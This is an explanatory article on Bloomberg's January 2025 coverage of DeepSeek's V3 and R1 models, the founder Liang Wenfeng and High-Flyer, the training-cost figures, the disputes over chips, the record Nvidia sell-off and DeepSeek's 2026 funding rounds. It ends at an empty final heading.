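# Zheping Huang and Bloomberg's coverage of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the January 2025 market shock

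## Who is Zheping Huang, and what did Bloomberg report about DeepSeek in January 2025?

Zheping Huang covers Chinese technology companies for Bloomberg News. In January 2025 the biggest story on that beat was DeepSeek, a little-known artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou whose newest models appeared to match the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. On Monday 27 January, this led investors in Asia, Europe and the United States to sell technology shares. Over two days Bloomberg published several stories about the company, its founder and investors' alarm.

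Huang has a master's degree in journalism from the University of Hong Kong and reported on China for the business news site Quartz, according to his World Economic Forum biography. He then worked at the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, before joining Bloomberg, where his bylines date back to at least April 2021. The Indian broadcaster NDTV and the American magazine Fortune republish Bloomberg stories and list his. Most of them are about China's big internet companies and their owners. Their subjects include the fortune of Zhang Yiming, founder of TikTok's parent ByteDance, a memo from Jack Ma to Alibaba's staff, Tencent's troubles with Chinese limits on gaming, and the resignation of a Baidu executive whose videos had made light of staff wellbeing.

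Huang came to AI through stories about chips and funding. In June 2024 he reported that ByteDance was talking with the American chip company Broadcom about a possible AI processor. That August he wrote about a funding round of $300 million or more that valued Moonshot, a Chinese AI startup, at $3.3 billion. DeepSeek had no funding rounds of that kind for reporters to cover, because a hedge fund firm was paying for it.

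It is unclear how much of the DeepSeek coverage was Huang's own work. Bloomberg published six main stories on 27 and 28 January. In the available copies, three have writers' names but do not credit Huang, either in the byline or for assistance, and the other three have no names. Fortune's list of his work ends in August 2024 and NDTV's in November 2023, both before DeepSeek was news. Two other Bloomberg reporters, Newley Purnell and Saritha Rai, appear more than once in the coverage. Purnell co-wrote two of the six stories, one of them with Rai. Rai was also the guest on a May 2025 Bloomberg podcast about DeepSeek's founder, which NDTV's *Who Is The Mysterious Founder Of China's DeepSeek* (2025) reproduces as a transcript.

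### DeepSeek, its models and the chip rules

DeepSeek builds large language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with money and computers from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund firm he had co-founded. DeepSeek has since turned to outside investors. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that in October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing.

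DeepSeek-V3 was DeepSeek's general-purpose model at the time. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on V3, is a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most in mathematics and programming, where one early mistake spoils the result. It also takes more computing per question, because the model generates the steps as well as the answer. DeepSeek's app showed users these steps, and people who reviewed it in the app stores liked seeing them.

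V3 and R1 are open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. News reports usually call such a model "open source", and Bloomberg's did too. In its announcement of R1, reproduced in Voice of Nigeria's *Chinese DeepSeek App Surges, America’s AI Questioned*, DeepSeek put the model under the very permissive MIT licence and told developers they could sell products based on it. They could also "distill" it, which means training a smaller model on its output. The difference between the model and the app matters for privacy. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China’s DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?*, noted that the app stores its users' data on servers in China, while an American who downloads the model can run it without connecting to those servers.

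US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China. They are aimed at GPUs, the chips, made mostly by Nvidia, that companies use to train and run AI models. The controls are meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train the best models. Chronicle.lu (2025), a Luxembourg news site, said the Biden administration widened these bans from 2021 onwards. Weaker chips still reached China. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which was less powerful than the products Washington most wanted to keep out of China, though others disputed their account. A strong and cheap Chinese model therefore cast doubt on the value of Nvidia's shares and the usefulness of the controls, and Bloomberg's reporters brought up both in all six stories.

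DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024, then released V3 on 26 December and the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Its app came out between those two releases, but sources disagree about the day. *What DeepSeek Achieved* (Liu and Qu, 2025), an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin Weekly, gives 15 January. *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* (Daily Sabah, 2025) gives 10 January, citing the app-data firm Sensor Tower. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich also gave 10 January in testimony to the US House of Representatives that April (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025).

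Accounts also differ on which model the app ran. Daily Sabah named V3, while Rai and Purnell named R1. The app may have run both, since DeepSeek's announcement invited people to try R1 through a feature called DeepThink.

People had downloaded the app 1.6 million times by 25 January, according to figures from the tracker App Figures cited by Rai and Purnell. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* records that by 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT to become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The sell-off came that same day, after attention to DeepSeek had grown very fast over the weekend of 25 and 26 January. The shares did not fall on fresh technical news, since R1 had been public for a week and DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3 for about a month.

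### Bloomberg's stories of 27 and 28 January

Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) covered the app's rise and was already in its third update at 8:21 UTC on the Monday. Only the copy on the South African site TechCentral names its writers, Vlad Savov and Newley Purnell, "with Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu". Lea and Lyu are analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's research arm, and a longer copy in The Edge Malaysia quotes their view of China's prospects in AI.

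Savov and Purnell reported that DeepSeek's app was first among free iPhone downloads in the United States and linked this to that morning's trading in Asia, where the Chinese AI company Iflytek rose and Advantest, a Japanese supplier to Nvidia, fell. The story is solid on those points. They had less evidence for their larger suggestion that America's lead in AI was in doubt. They quoted praise from the American investor Marc Andreessen and a remark by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee that Americans are better at research and the Chinese at engineering. Lee had said this at a conference in Hong Kong earlier that month, so he was not responding to the events of that weekend.

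Abhishek Vishnoi and Winnie Hsu wrote the market story, *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025). Fortune posted it under that headline, which no other version of the coverage used, at 1:20 a.m. New York time, about eight hours before American exchanges opened. Vishnoi and Hsu had to work from share prices in Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong, overnight quotes for Nvidia, and futures, which are contracts whose prices show where traders expect an index to go. The exchanges in Taiwan and South Korea, home to several of the world's largest chipmakers, were closed for holidays.

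The reporters wanted to explain why people were selling, so they quoted people who trade or advise on shares, none of whom were AI researchers. Their reporting is good evidence of what investors believed that morning, but much weaker evidence that the investors were right. One of the people quoted, Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets, was fairly cautious. She thought DeepSeek might not pose a significant threat yet and expected later competitors to catch up faster.

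The explainer by Saritha Rai and Newley Purnell followed at 11:46 a.m. New York time, and they revised it after the market closed. Written as questions and answers for readers who had never heard of DeepSeek, it covers the company, its founder, its rivals, the share losses and the export controls. Rai and Purnell attributed the claims about R1's test scores to DeepSeek. In trials they reported, the chatbot gave detailed answers about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, but declined to discuss Xi Jinping.

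The article shows some signs of haste. An early version misstated Meta's share price and had to be corrected, and the opening line calls DeepSeek "just over a year old", although the company dates from 2023. Bloomberg was still revising that line the next day. The Fortune copy describes "breakthrough" models at a fraction of "the cost" of the best chatbots. Bloomberg's *All About DeepSeek and Its Lower-Cost AI Model* (2025), in the version of 13:05 UTC on 28 January, omits "breakthrough" and refers to "development cost", which at least separates the cost of making a model from the price of using it.

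By then DeepSeek's app had gone down for more than an hour, its longest major outage since the company began publishing status reports. DeepSeek then restricted new registrations to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers and did not say for how long. Bloomberg reported this in *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025), which it updated for the second time at 00:30 UTC on the Tuesday. The full text is available as NDTV's *China's AI Startup DeepSeek Hit By "Malicious Attacks" Amid Sudden Fame* (2025), which does not name the writers.

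DeepSeek blamed the outage on "large-scale malicious attacks". Bloomberg's reporters wrote that the company "claimed" this, and attributed the outage to the rush of new users. Later evidence gives DeepSeek's explanation some support. The security company NSFocus found a series of DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic until it fails, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*, and the disruption lasted several days. The attacks and the rush of new users could both have contributed.

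Much of the outage story reuses older text. Its passages on DeepSeek's costs and on censorship, along with Kai-Fu Lee's remark, match the longer copy of the download-chart story almost word for word. News agencies routinely reuse text when they update a running story. Because the cost claim in both stories comes from the same reporting, the second story does not independently confirm the first.

On 28 January Bloomberg also published a profile of Liang, which The Edge Singapore ran as Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* and TechCentral ran under its own headline. Neither copy names a writer. The reporters wanted to find out who Liang was and how a hedge fund firm came to produce an AI lab. Liang seldom speaks in public, and his words in the profile come from earlier interviews, mainly with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. The other sources are High-Flyer's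 letters and brochures, outside experts, and Zihan Wang, a doctoral student who had interned at DeepSeek for six months. Of the six stories, this one has the most original reporting about the company.

The sixth, Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs*, again had no byline. It gathered posts from the social media platform Weibo to show that many people in China saw DeepSeek's success as a national one. Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game Black Myth: Wukong, wrote that it might change the country's fortune, and was delighted that the company was purely Chinese. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the state-backed newspaper Global Times, thought it had shaken the "myth of America's invincibility in high tech". One user argued that the fall in American shares proved the chip bans had failed completely and had hurt the United States more than China.

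Bloomberg's reporters compared these reactions with pride in earlier achievements, such as the Huawei phone that ran on an advanced chip made in China, but cautioned that Chinese chipmakers were still thought to be several generations behind Taiwan's TSMC. They also attributed the excitement to mainland China's limited access to foreign AI tools, which meant that DeepSeek was the first chatbot of this quality many people there had used. Some were amazed by its essays and stories, and others described it as a therapist or a close friend.

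The posts convey a mood but don't establish how common it was. Feng and Hu are celebrities, the other users are anonymous, and Weibo operates under state censorship. Newspapers could also make the mood seem stronger by changing the headline. Gulf News ran the same text as *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs*, though the word "gloat" doesn't appear in the story. The post that spread furthest in China was a joke mocking the market, an answer from DeepSeek's own chatbot on why Nvidia's shares had plunged. It listed six factors, including interest rates and Nvidia's high valuation, and added that the fall had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

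## How did Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund come to pay for an AI lab?

High-Flyer made large sums by using AI to pick stocks. It spent some of that money on Nvidia GPUs and later on DeepSeek, which could also use the GPUs. Bloomberg told this story in its January profile of Liang. Its magazine, Bloomberg Businessweek, covered him again in its June 2025 cover story, *The "Tech Madman" founder threatening US dominance in the AI race*. Saritha Rai and her colleagues spoke to 11 of Liang's former employees and about three dozen analysts, investors and executives for that story. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista published the article in Spanish.

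### High-Flyer's rise and losses

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, a poor city in the southern province of Guangdong, where his father taught at a primary school. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, stayed for a master's degree, and has never studied or worked outside mainland China.

In 2008 Liang and two former classmates began trading Chinese shares. Unlike most founders of Chinese quantitative funds, they had never traded abroad or for a financial institution. They first chose trades by their own judgment, then tried arbitrage, which exploits small price differences between related assets. In 2015 they settled on using a computer program to trade by fixed rules and founded High-Flyer.

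Quantitative funds look for "factors", measurable features of a stock that help predict how its price will move. High-Flyer's first model used only prices and trading volumes. In 2016 the founders tried machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without a person specifying them. Simon Lu, the firm's chief executive, said in 2020 that machine learning had revealed new factors and more complicated connections between them. The firm claimed in a marketing brochure that year that its main product had beaten the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares, by a combined 120 percentage points over three years. Investors found this convincing, and by 2021 High-Flyer was managing more than 90 billion yuan.

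Later that year its funds fell sharply, some by more than ever before. In December 2021 High-Flyer told investors "We feel deeply guilty" and explained that its AI had mistimed trades when prices were swinging widely. It stopped accepting new money. Three months later its head of marketing advised clients sensitive to volatility to withdraw their money, advice fund managers very rarely give. By January 2025 the firm's assets had shrunk to about 60 billion yuan.

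Bloomberg's profile gives High-Flyer's peak size as more than $12 billion, while Bloomberg Businessweek gives $14.1 billion in December 2021. The difference is probably just the exchange rate, since 90 billion yuan was worth about $14 billion in 2021 and a little over $12 billion in January 2025.

### Where the 10,000 GPUs came from

Liang began recruiting seriously for an AI division in 2019, according to Businessweek. By the start of the pandemic his team had built a cluster, a group of processors that work together as one machine. It had about 1,000 Nvidia 2080Ti cards, a type popular with gamers, and 100 of Nvidia's more specialised Volta chips. The cluster trained a new economic model in under four days, a job that had taken High-Flyer's older computers two months.

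The second cluster was much bigger, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang for a 36Kr sub-brand, put its cost at 1 billion yuan, compared with about 200 million for the first. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a technical paper by the engineers who ran the second cluster, confirmed the number of chips and explained how they had kept costs down. They used the version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot and wrote their own software to make up for its slower connections. By their account, this gave 80% of the performance of Nvidia's ready-made A100 system for less than 60% of the power, and roughly halved construction costs. Liang's engineers were therefore already saving money on hardware before DeepSeek became known for it.

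Bloomberg's profile says High-Flyer had amassed the 10,000 GPUs in 2021. Businessweek found that the firm had announced about 5,000 A100s on social media in January 2022 and 10,000 that March. Businessweek's dates are more convincing because they come from High-Flyer's own announcements, though the firm may have had the chips for some time before announcing them. It had started buying earlier. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) cites the Financial Times for purchases from 2021, and Caixin Global's *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* (2025) says High-Flyer had been stockpiling Nvidia chips since 2019. The profile's date may be the year when buying picked up, not the year when the cluster was complete.

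On either date, High-Flyer had the chips before the United States restricted their sale to China, so it did not evade a ban by buying these 10,000. About six months after the March announcement, Nvidia warned that new rules might affect A100 exports to China. The later dispute was over how many other chips DeepSeek obtained.

High-Flyer announced the first 5,000 A100s only a month after apologising for how its AI had handled investors' money. A former High-Flyer engineer who worked on the cluster told Businessweek that the purchases made commercial sense because more computing power would mean better models and bigger trading profits. The engineer also said Liang was obsessed with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, and called it his "expensive hobby". Liang was the largest user of the growing cluster, and the engineer estimated that 80% of the computing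 power used to develop models was assigned to his username.

That estimate comes from one anonymous person, and some of the work under Liang's username may have been other people's. But it fits with what others have said. Zihan Wang, the former intern, told Bloomberg that Liang was still running many experiments himself in 2024. Liang had also compared buying the GPUs to buying a piano in 2023, according to *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025). Businessweek's reporters could not establish how much of the cluster was for trading and how much for the hobby.

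High-Flyer could afford both clusters. Fund managers usually charge clients a yearly percentage of the money they manage, plus a share of any profits. At 1% a year, the rate one analyst has assumed for High-Flyer, managing 90 billion yuan would bring in 900 million yuan before any share of profits. That is nearly the cost of the second cluster, which the engineer recalled as a small amount of money for Liang at the time.

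### DeepSeek's staff and Liang's ideas

In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, High-Flyer announced that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. DeepSeek followed a month later as a separate research lab with offices in Hangzhou and Beijing. Liang has said High-Flyer's research and development budget funded the lab's research. Neither Bloomberg account gives the size of that budget. 暗涌Waves estimated in 2023 that a company needed 50 million yuan to start on large models and about 10 million for each training run, so the computers High-Flyer already owned were worth far more than the cash a new lab needed to start.

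Liang moved some engineers from High-Flyer and hired others from Microsoft's Beijing office and from leading Chinese universities and technology companies. Bloomberg's profile describes many of the recruits as new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, and medallists from academic Olympiads. Liang described his recruits similarly in a July 2024 interview with the journalist Lily Yu for the same 36Kr sub-brand. He said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2, the model before V3, had returned from overseas. He looked for passion and curiosity, and thought the best people would come because DeepSeek was working on the hardest problems.

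In the same interview he argued that Chinese companies were held back by a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people, not by a lack of money. "More investments do not equal more innovation," he said, because otherwise the big firms would already have monopolised it. Bloomberg's profile dates this remark to 2023, which is probably a mistake, since it appears in the 2024 interview alongside other remarks the profile quotes. Liang may, however, have said it twice.

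Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cited, and that China would always be a follower if it never closed that gap. Most Chinese companies at the time were copying the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and building products on top. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted products quickly, but DeepSeek wanted AGI, so it had to find designs that got more out of limited computing power. He estimated that the best Chinese efforts needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement and poorer use of data doubled it again.

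Liang also explained why DeepSeek gave its models away. He said that any advantage from secrecy would be temporary, and that the company's real protection was a team that kept learning. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and the respect it earned helped to attract researchers. Having a hedge fund firm behind him made this position easier to take. He told Yu that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, so it had no plans to raise any in the short term.

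Liang said DeepSeek was run "entirely bottom-up", with staff choosing their own work and using the GPUs at any time without asking. One young researcher's interest had led to multi-head latent attention, a method that cuts the memory a model needs to generate text, though it took a team months to get it working. Businessweek's interviews partly support this account. Bo Liu, who joined as a student researcher, said nobody at DeepSeek was working on the systems needed for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, so Liang let him build them. DeepSeek paid interns $140 a day and $420 a month towards housing, which was generous for China but about a third of what American AI companies paid.

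Former employees also said Liang was closely involved in the technical work. He stopped at people's desks to ask for news, asked precise questions about model design and computing costs, and announced advances himself on the company's messaging system. He made at least one big technical bet himself. Two former researchers said he had committed DeepSeek to sparsity, which means dividing a model into many "experts" and using only the few that suit each question. The French company Mistral had released a model that used two of its eight experts for each query. Liang pushed for many more experts, which caused considerable argument inside DeepSeek because splitting knowledge too finely can make a model's answers worse. So "entirely bottom-up" was an exaggeration, although Liang had told Yu that management put resources behind promising ideas.

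Most of these former employees spoke anonymously, and Liang did not respond to Businessweek's requests for comment. Their accounts are still better evidence of how he runs the company than the January profile, where the only sources on this were Liang's own words and one former intern.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek since 2025

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reports that High-Flyer's funds recovered strongly, returning 56.6% on average in 2025, second among Chinese quantitative firms managing more than 10 billion yuan. The whole industry had a good year, and comparable Chinese funds that only bet on rising prices gained 35%. High-Flyer was by then managing more than 70 billion yuan. Li Minghong, an investment director at the Shanghai fund firm E Tiger, estimated that High-Flyer could have earned over $700 million in fees, assuming it charged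 1% of assets and 20% of profits. In January 2025 Bloomberg had valued Liang's presumed 51% stake in High-Flyer at $71 million, which looks far too low if Li's estimate is close.

DeepSeek turned to outside investors in 2026, partly to expand its computing capacity, less than two years after Liang had said that money was not the problem. Its first funding round closed in June and raised $7 billion, Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund for the AI industry. Liang led the round himself and so kept control of the company, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. DeepSeek's valuation of roughly $50 billion helped raise his fortune to $36 billion, the largest of any founder of an AI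 model company.

A second round began within weeks, and in July DeepSeek suspended it. Fan and Li's sources said Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. In a transcript that had gone viral, he supposedly spoke of China's dependence on Nvidia and its continuing lag behind the United States. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

The talks resumed, and the round grew to about ten times the 10 billion yuan minimum DeepSeek had set in July. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported on 22 October that the company had raised its target twice and that analysts expected it to list its shares soon. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the total at nearly $16 billion. The most recent figures, published on 20 November in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*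 (2026), are about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) raised at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount. Company registration records show that the new investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which is consistent with those figures, although the valuation may have been calculated from the reported amount.

The records are clearer about the backers. Tencent and funds backed by CATL were the largest, each contributing about 9.6% of the money. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an arm of the broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%, and the investment firm Monolith contributed 7.2%. Smaller investors include China Telecom, the delivery company Meituan and the carmaker Geely.

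Liang has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep releasing open models and put research ahead of quick profits, but it is becoming a sizeable business. In September he told investors that its sales were running at $1 billion a year, more than double the rate of a few months earlier, according to a report in The Information cited in *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (Cheng, 2026). Most of that revenue comes from businesses and developers who pay to use its models. At that rate, DeepSeek takes in more in a year than Li estimates High-Flyer earned in 2025.

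## How cheap were the models, and why did the claim move share prices?

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2, the assumed hourly price of renting an Nvidia H800 chip. DeepSeek mostly runs its own machines, so the figure estimates what renting the same computing power would have cost.

The hours cover the full training of the released model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The same paper warned that they exclude earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove part of a design to see what it contributed. Even specialists could miss this warning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* objected that the numbers in circulation were "not yet true". A note added after a reader's prompt says that DeepSeek had openly called them partial.

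The $6 million figure also excludes staff and hardware. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared quoting it to presenting the price of one item on a product's parts list as the price of the whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

### Why V3 needed so little computing

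V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. Liang had bet on this sparsity, in which a small part of the network selects which experts to use.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 18 times as many, but it would probably also be a better model, so the saving for a given level of ability is smaller. Using only some of the parameters for each token doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the machines must still hold all 671 billion.

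DeepSeek's other savings were less dramatic. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had done this for some time. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, which improved the model for the same amount of computing. Multi-head latent attention mainly made the finished model cheaper to run, cutting the memory it needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%.

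*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to estimate that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. This shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are true, since outsiders can count the parameters in the published model but can't verify the amount of training text or the hours.

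### What R1 added

In January 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek knew what it had cost to turn V3 into R1. The company first gave a figure that September, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in Nature. Training had taken 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rate of $2 an hour. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), divides the total into three parts.

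| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, the base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1-Zero learned to reason purely by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. Its training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1's took about 80 hours on the same machines. The total again leaves out preparatory work, which DeepSeek did on older A100 chips with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

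The new figure, $294,000, was as easy to misread as the old one. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, says in its introduction that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, but later explains that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model. The new figure is also evidence against a suspicion Patel and colleagues voiced in January, that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's computing because the amount would reveal more GPUs than the company admitted to. By DeepSeek's account, R1 needed only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3.

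### How Bloomberg worded the claim

Bloomberg's first stories did not give the $5.6 million figure. In the download-chart story, as The Edge Malaysia ran it, the reporters wrote that development costs were "not fully documented", but that DeepSeek's figures suggested "only a fraction" of what OpenAI's latest models had cost. Rai and Purnell used nearly the same words in their explainer. The caution was justified, but both stories referred to the cost of training and developing the models, and DeepSeek had published no figure for development. Readers could easily conclude from this wording that the whole project had been cheap.

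Other outlets made stronger claims. McKenna (2025) reported in the Fortune story *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that DeepSeek had developed its model in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. This compares the cost of V3's final training run with the cost of developing o1, even though V3 was not a reasoning model.

By June, Businessweek's reporters wrote that the $5.6 million probably covered only the last stage, and that DeepSeek had not disclosed the overall cost of producing its AI. This was an improvement, but they made a different mistake in describing that stage. In El Cronista's translation, they called it a process of refinement that turns prototypes into a finished product, but the GPU-hours include the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, by far the largest computation in making the model.

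The best-known complaint came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who told Bloomberg Television in February 2025 that the cost claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). The figure does cover only that round, but DeepSeek's engineers had said so themselves, so the criticism is unfair to them and applies much better to the people who repeated the number. Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models, but gave no figures.

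He had a stronger point when he said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the amount needed falls fourfold each year, and an estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that it falls tenfold. V3 came out 21 months after OpenAI's GPT-4. At those rates, matching GPT-4 by then should have cost between about 2% and 9% of the original price, and Businessweek put V3 at roughly 5%. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than this comparison suggests. Still, ordinary progress since GPT-4 accounted for much of the cost gap that startled investors.

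Some of DeepSeek's savings may have come from using work that OpenAI had paid for. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data for distillation. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that V3's training text, taken from the web, would include some AI-generated writing. According to Scientific American, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not rule out copying but thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that the method probably worked without it.

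### The argument over chips

Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he suspected DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s", chips that US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. Sherwood News considered most such suspicions speculation.

Patel and colleagues also gave a figure of 50,000, but for all Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100 and two versions Nvidia had adapted to the export rules, the H800 and the H20. They warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". They believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s, and that it shared all these chips with High-Flyer. By their estimate, only about a fifth of the chips were banned H100s. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and could still sell H20s there in January 2025.

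Three former employees rejected the estimate, telling Businessweek that DeepSeek had fewer than 20,000 GPUs. Bo Liu, the former student researcher, accused SemiAnalysis of spreading lies, but the firm stood by its report. If most of the H20s had yet to arrive, the two counts are closer than they look, and the main disagreement is over the H100s. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, bought after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a September Reuters story on CTV News. In the same story, Reuters presented DeepSeek's acknowledgment that it had used A100s as its first, although High-Flyer had announced its 10,000 A100s in 2022.

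None of these chip counts contradicts the $5.6 million figure. To fit 2.788 million GPU-hours into the two months that McKenna reported, DeepSeek needed about 1,900 GPUs, far fewer than even its former employees said it had. Having more GPUs would mean that the company had spent more on the experiments behind V3. The chip count is useful for estimating DeepSeek's total costs and judging the export controls, but it is little help in estimating the cost of the final training run.

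### Why investors sold

Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek had matched leading American models with fewer and weaker chips, other companies could do the same and would need fewer of Nvidia's most expensive GPUs. Technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft, whose data centres accounted for much of the demand, would then cut their budgets. Nvidia's sales and profits would fall, as would those of the companies that supply it with equipment or sell electricity to data centres.

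Before the American markets opened, Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg that DeepSeek could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain" (Vishnoi, Hsu and Barnert, 2025, *DeepSeek buzz puts tech stocks on track for $1 trillion wipeout*). Jun Rong Yeap of the broker IG raised a second worry in the download-chart story, asking whether American companies could keep charging as much for AI if a cheap rival existed.

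These doubts hurt share prices more because prices were already high relative to expected profits. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, traded at 27 times its companies' expected profits for the coming year, compared with an average of 24 over the previous three years. Nvidia traded at 33 times expected profits, slightly below its own average. Buyers at such prices are paying mostly for profits years away, so a small loss of confidence in future growth can lower the price a lot.

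Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. That was the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock-market history, more than twice the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The dollar loss was a record partly because Nvidia was the world's most valuable company. Its shares had fallen as much in percentage terms in March 2020.

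Most of the other losses fit the investors' reasoning. McKenna reported that by mid-afternoon the chip company Broadcom had fallen more than 19% and the power company Vistra more than a quarter. Meta's shares recovered and closed higher, which makes sense if cheaper AI would save money for companies that buy chips. Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025) lists Meta among the sharp fallers, but Rai and Purnell's corrected account has it ending the day up.

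An early Bloomberg headline put Nvidia's loss at $465 billion because the reporters wrote it soon after the market opened, when the shares were down as much as 13%. Before the opening, a drop of just over 10% had implied a loss of about $340 billion. The Edge Malaysia kept the $465 billion version online, while The Edge Singapore's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* is the version from after the close. The early figure was already a record, so only the number in the headline had to change.

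The often-repeated $1 trillion refers to two figures, which cover different shares at different times. The first appeared in the story by Vishnoi and colleagues, which Fortune posted at 5:58 a.m. New York time. It was a projection of what the Nasdaq 100 and Europe's main technology index would lose together "if the losses hold". By 8:30 a.m. the projection had risen to $1.2 trillion, according to a later version that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. After the close, Semafor reported that the American stock market alone had lost roughly $1 trillion. Nvidia accounted for more than half of that loss.

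### Why the shares fell a month late

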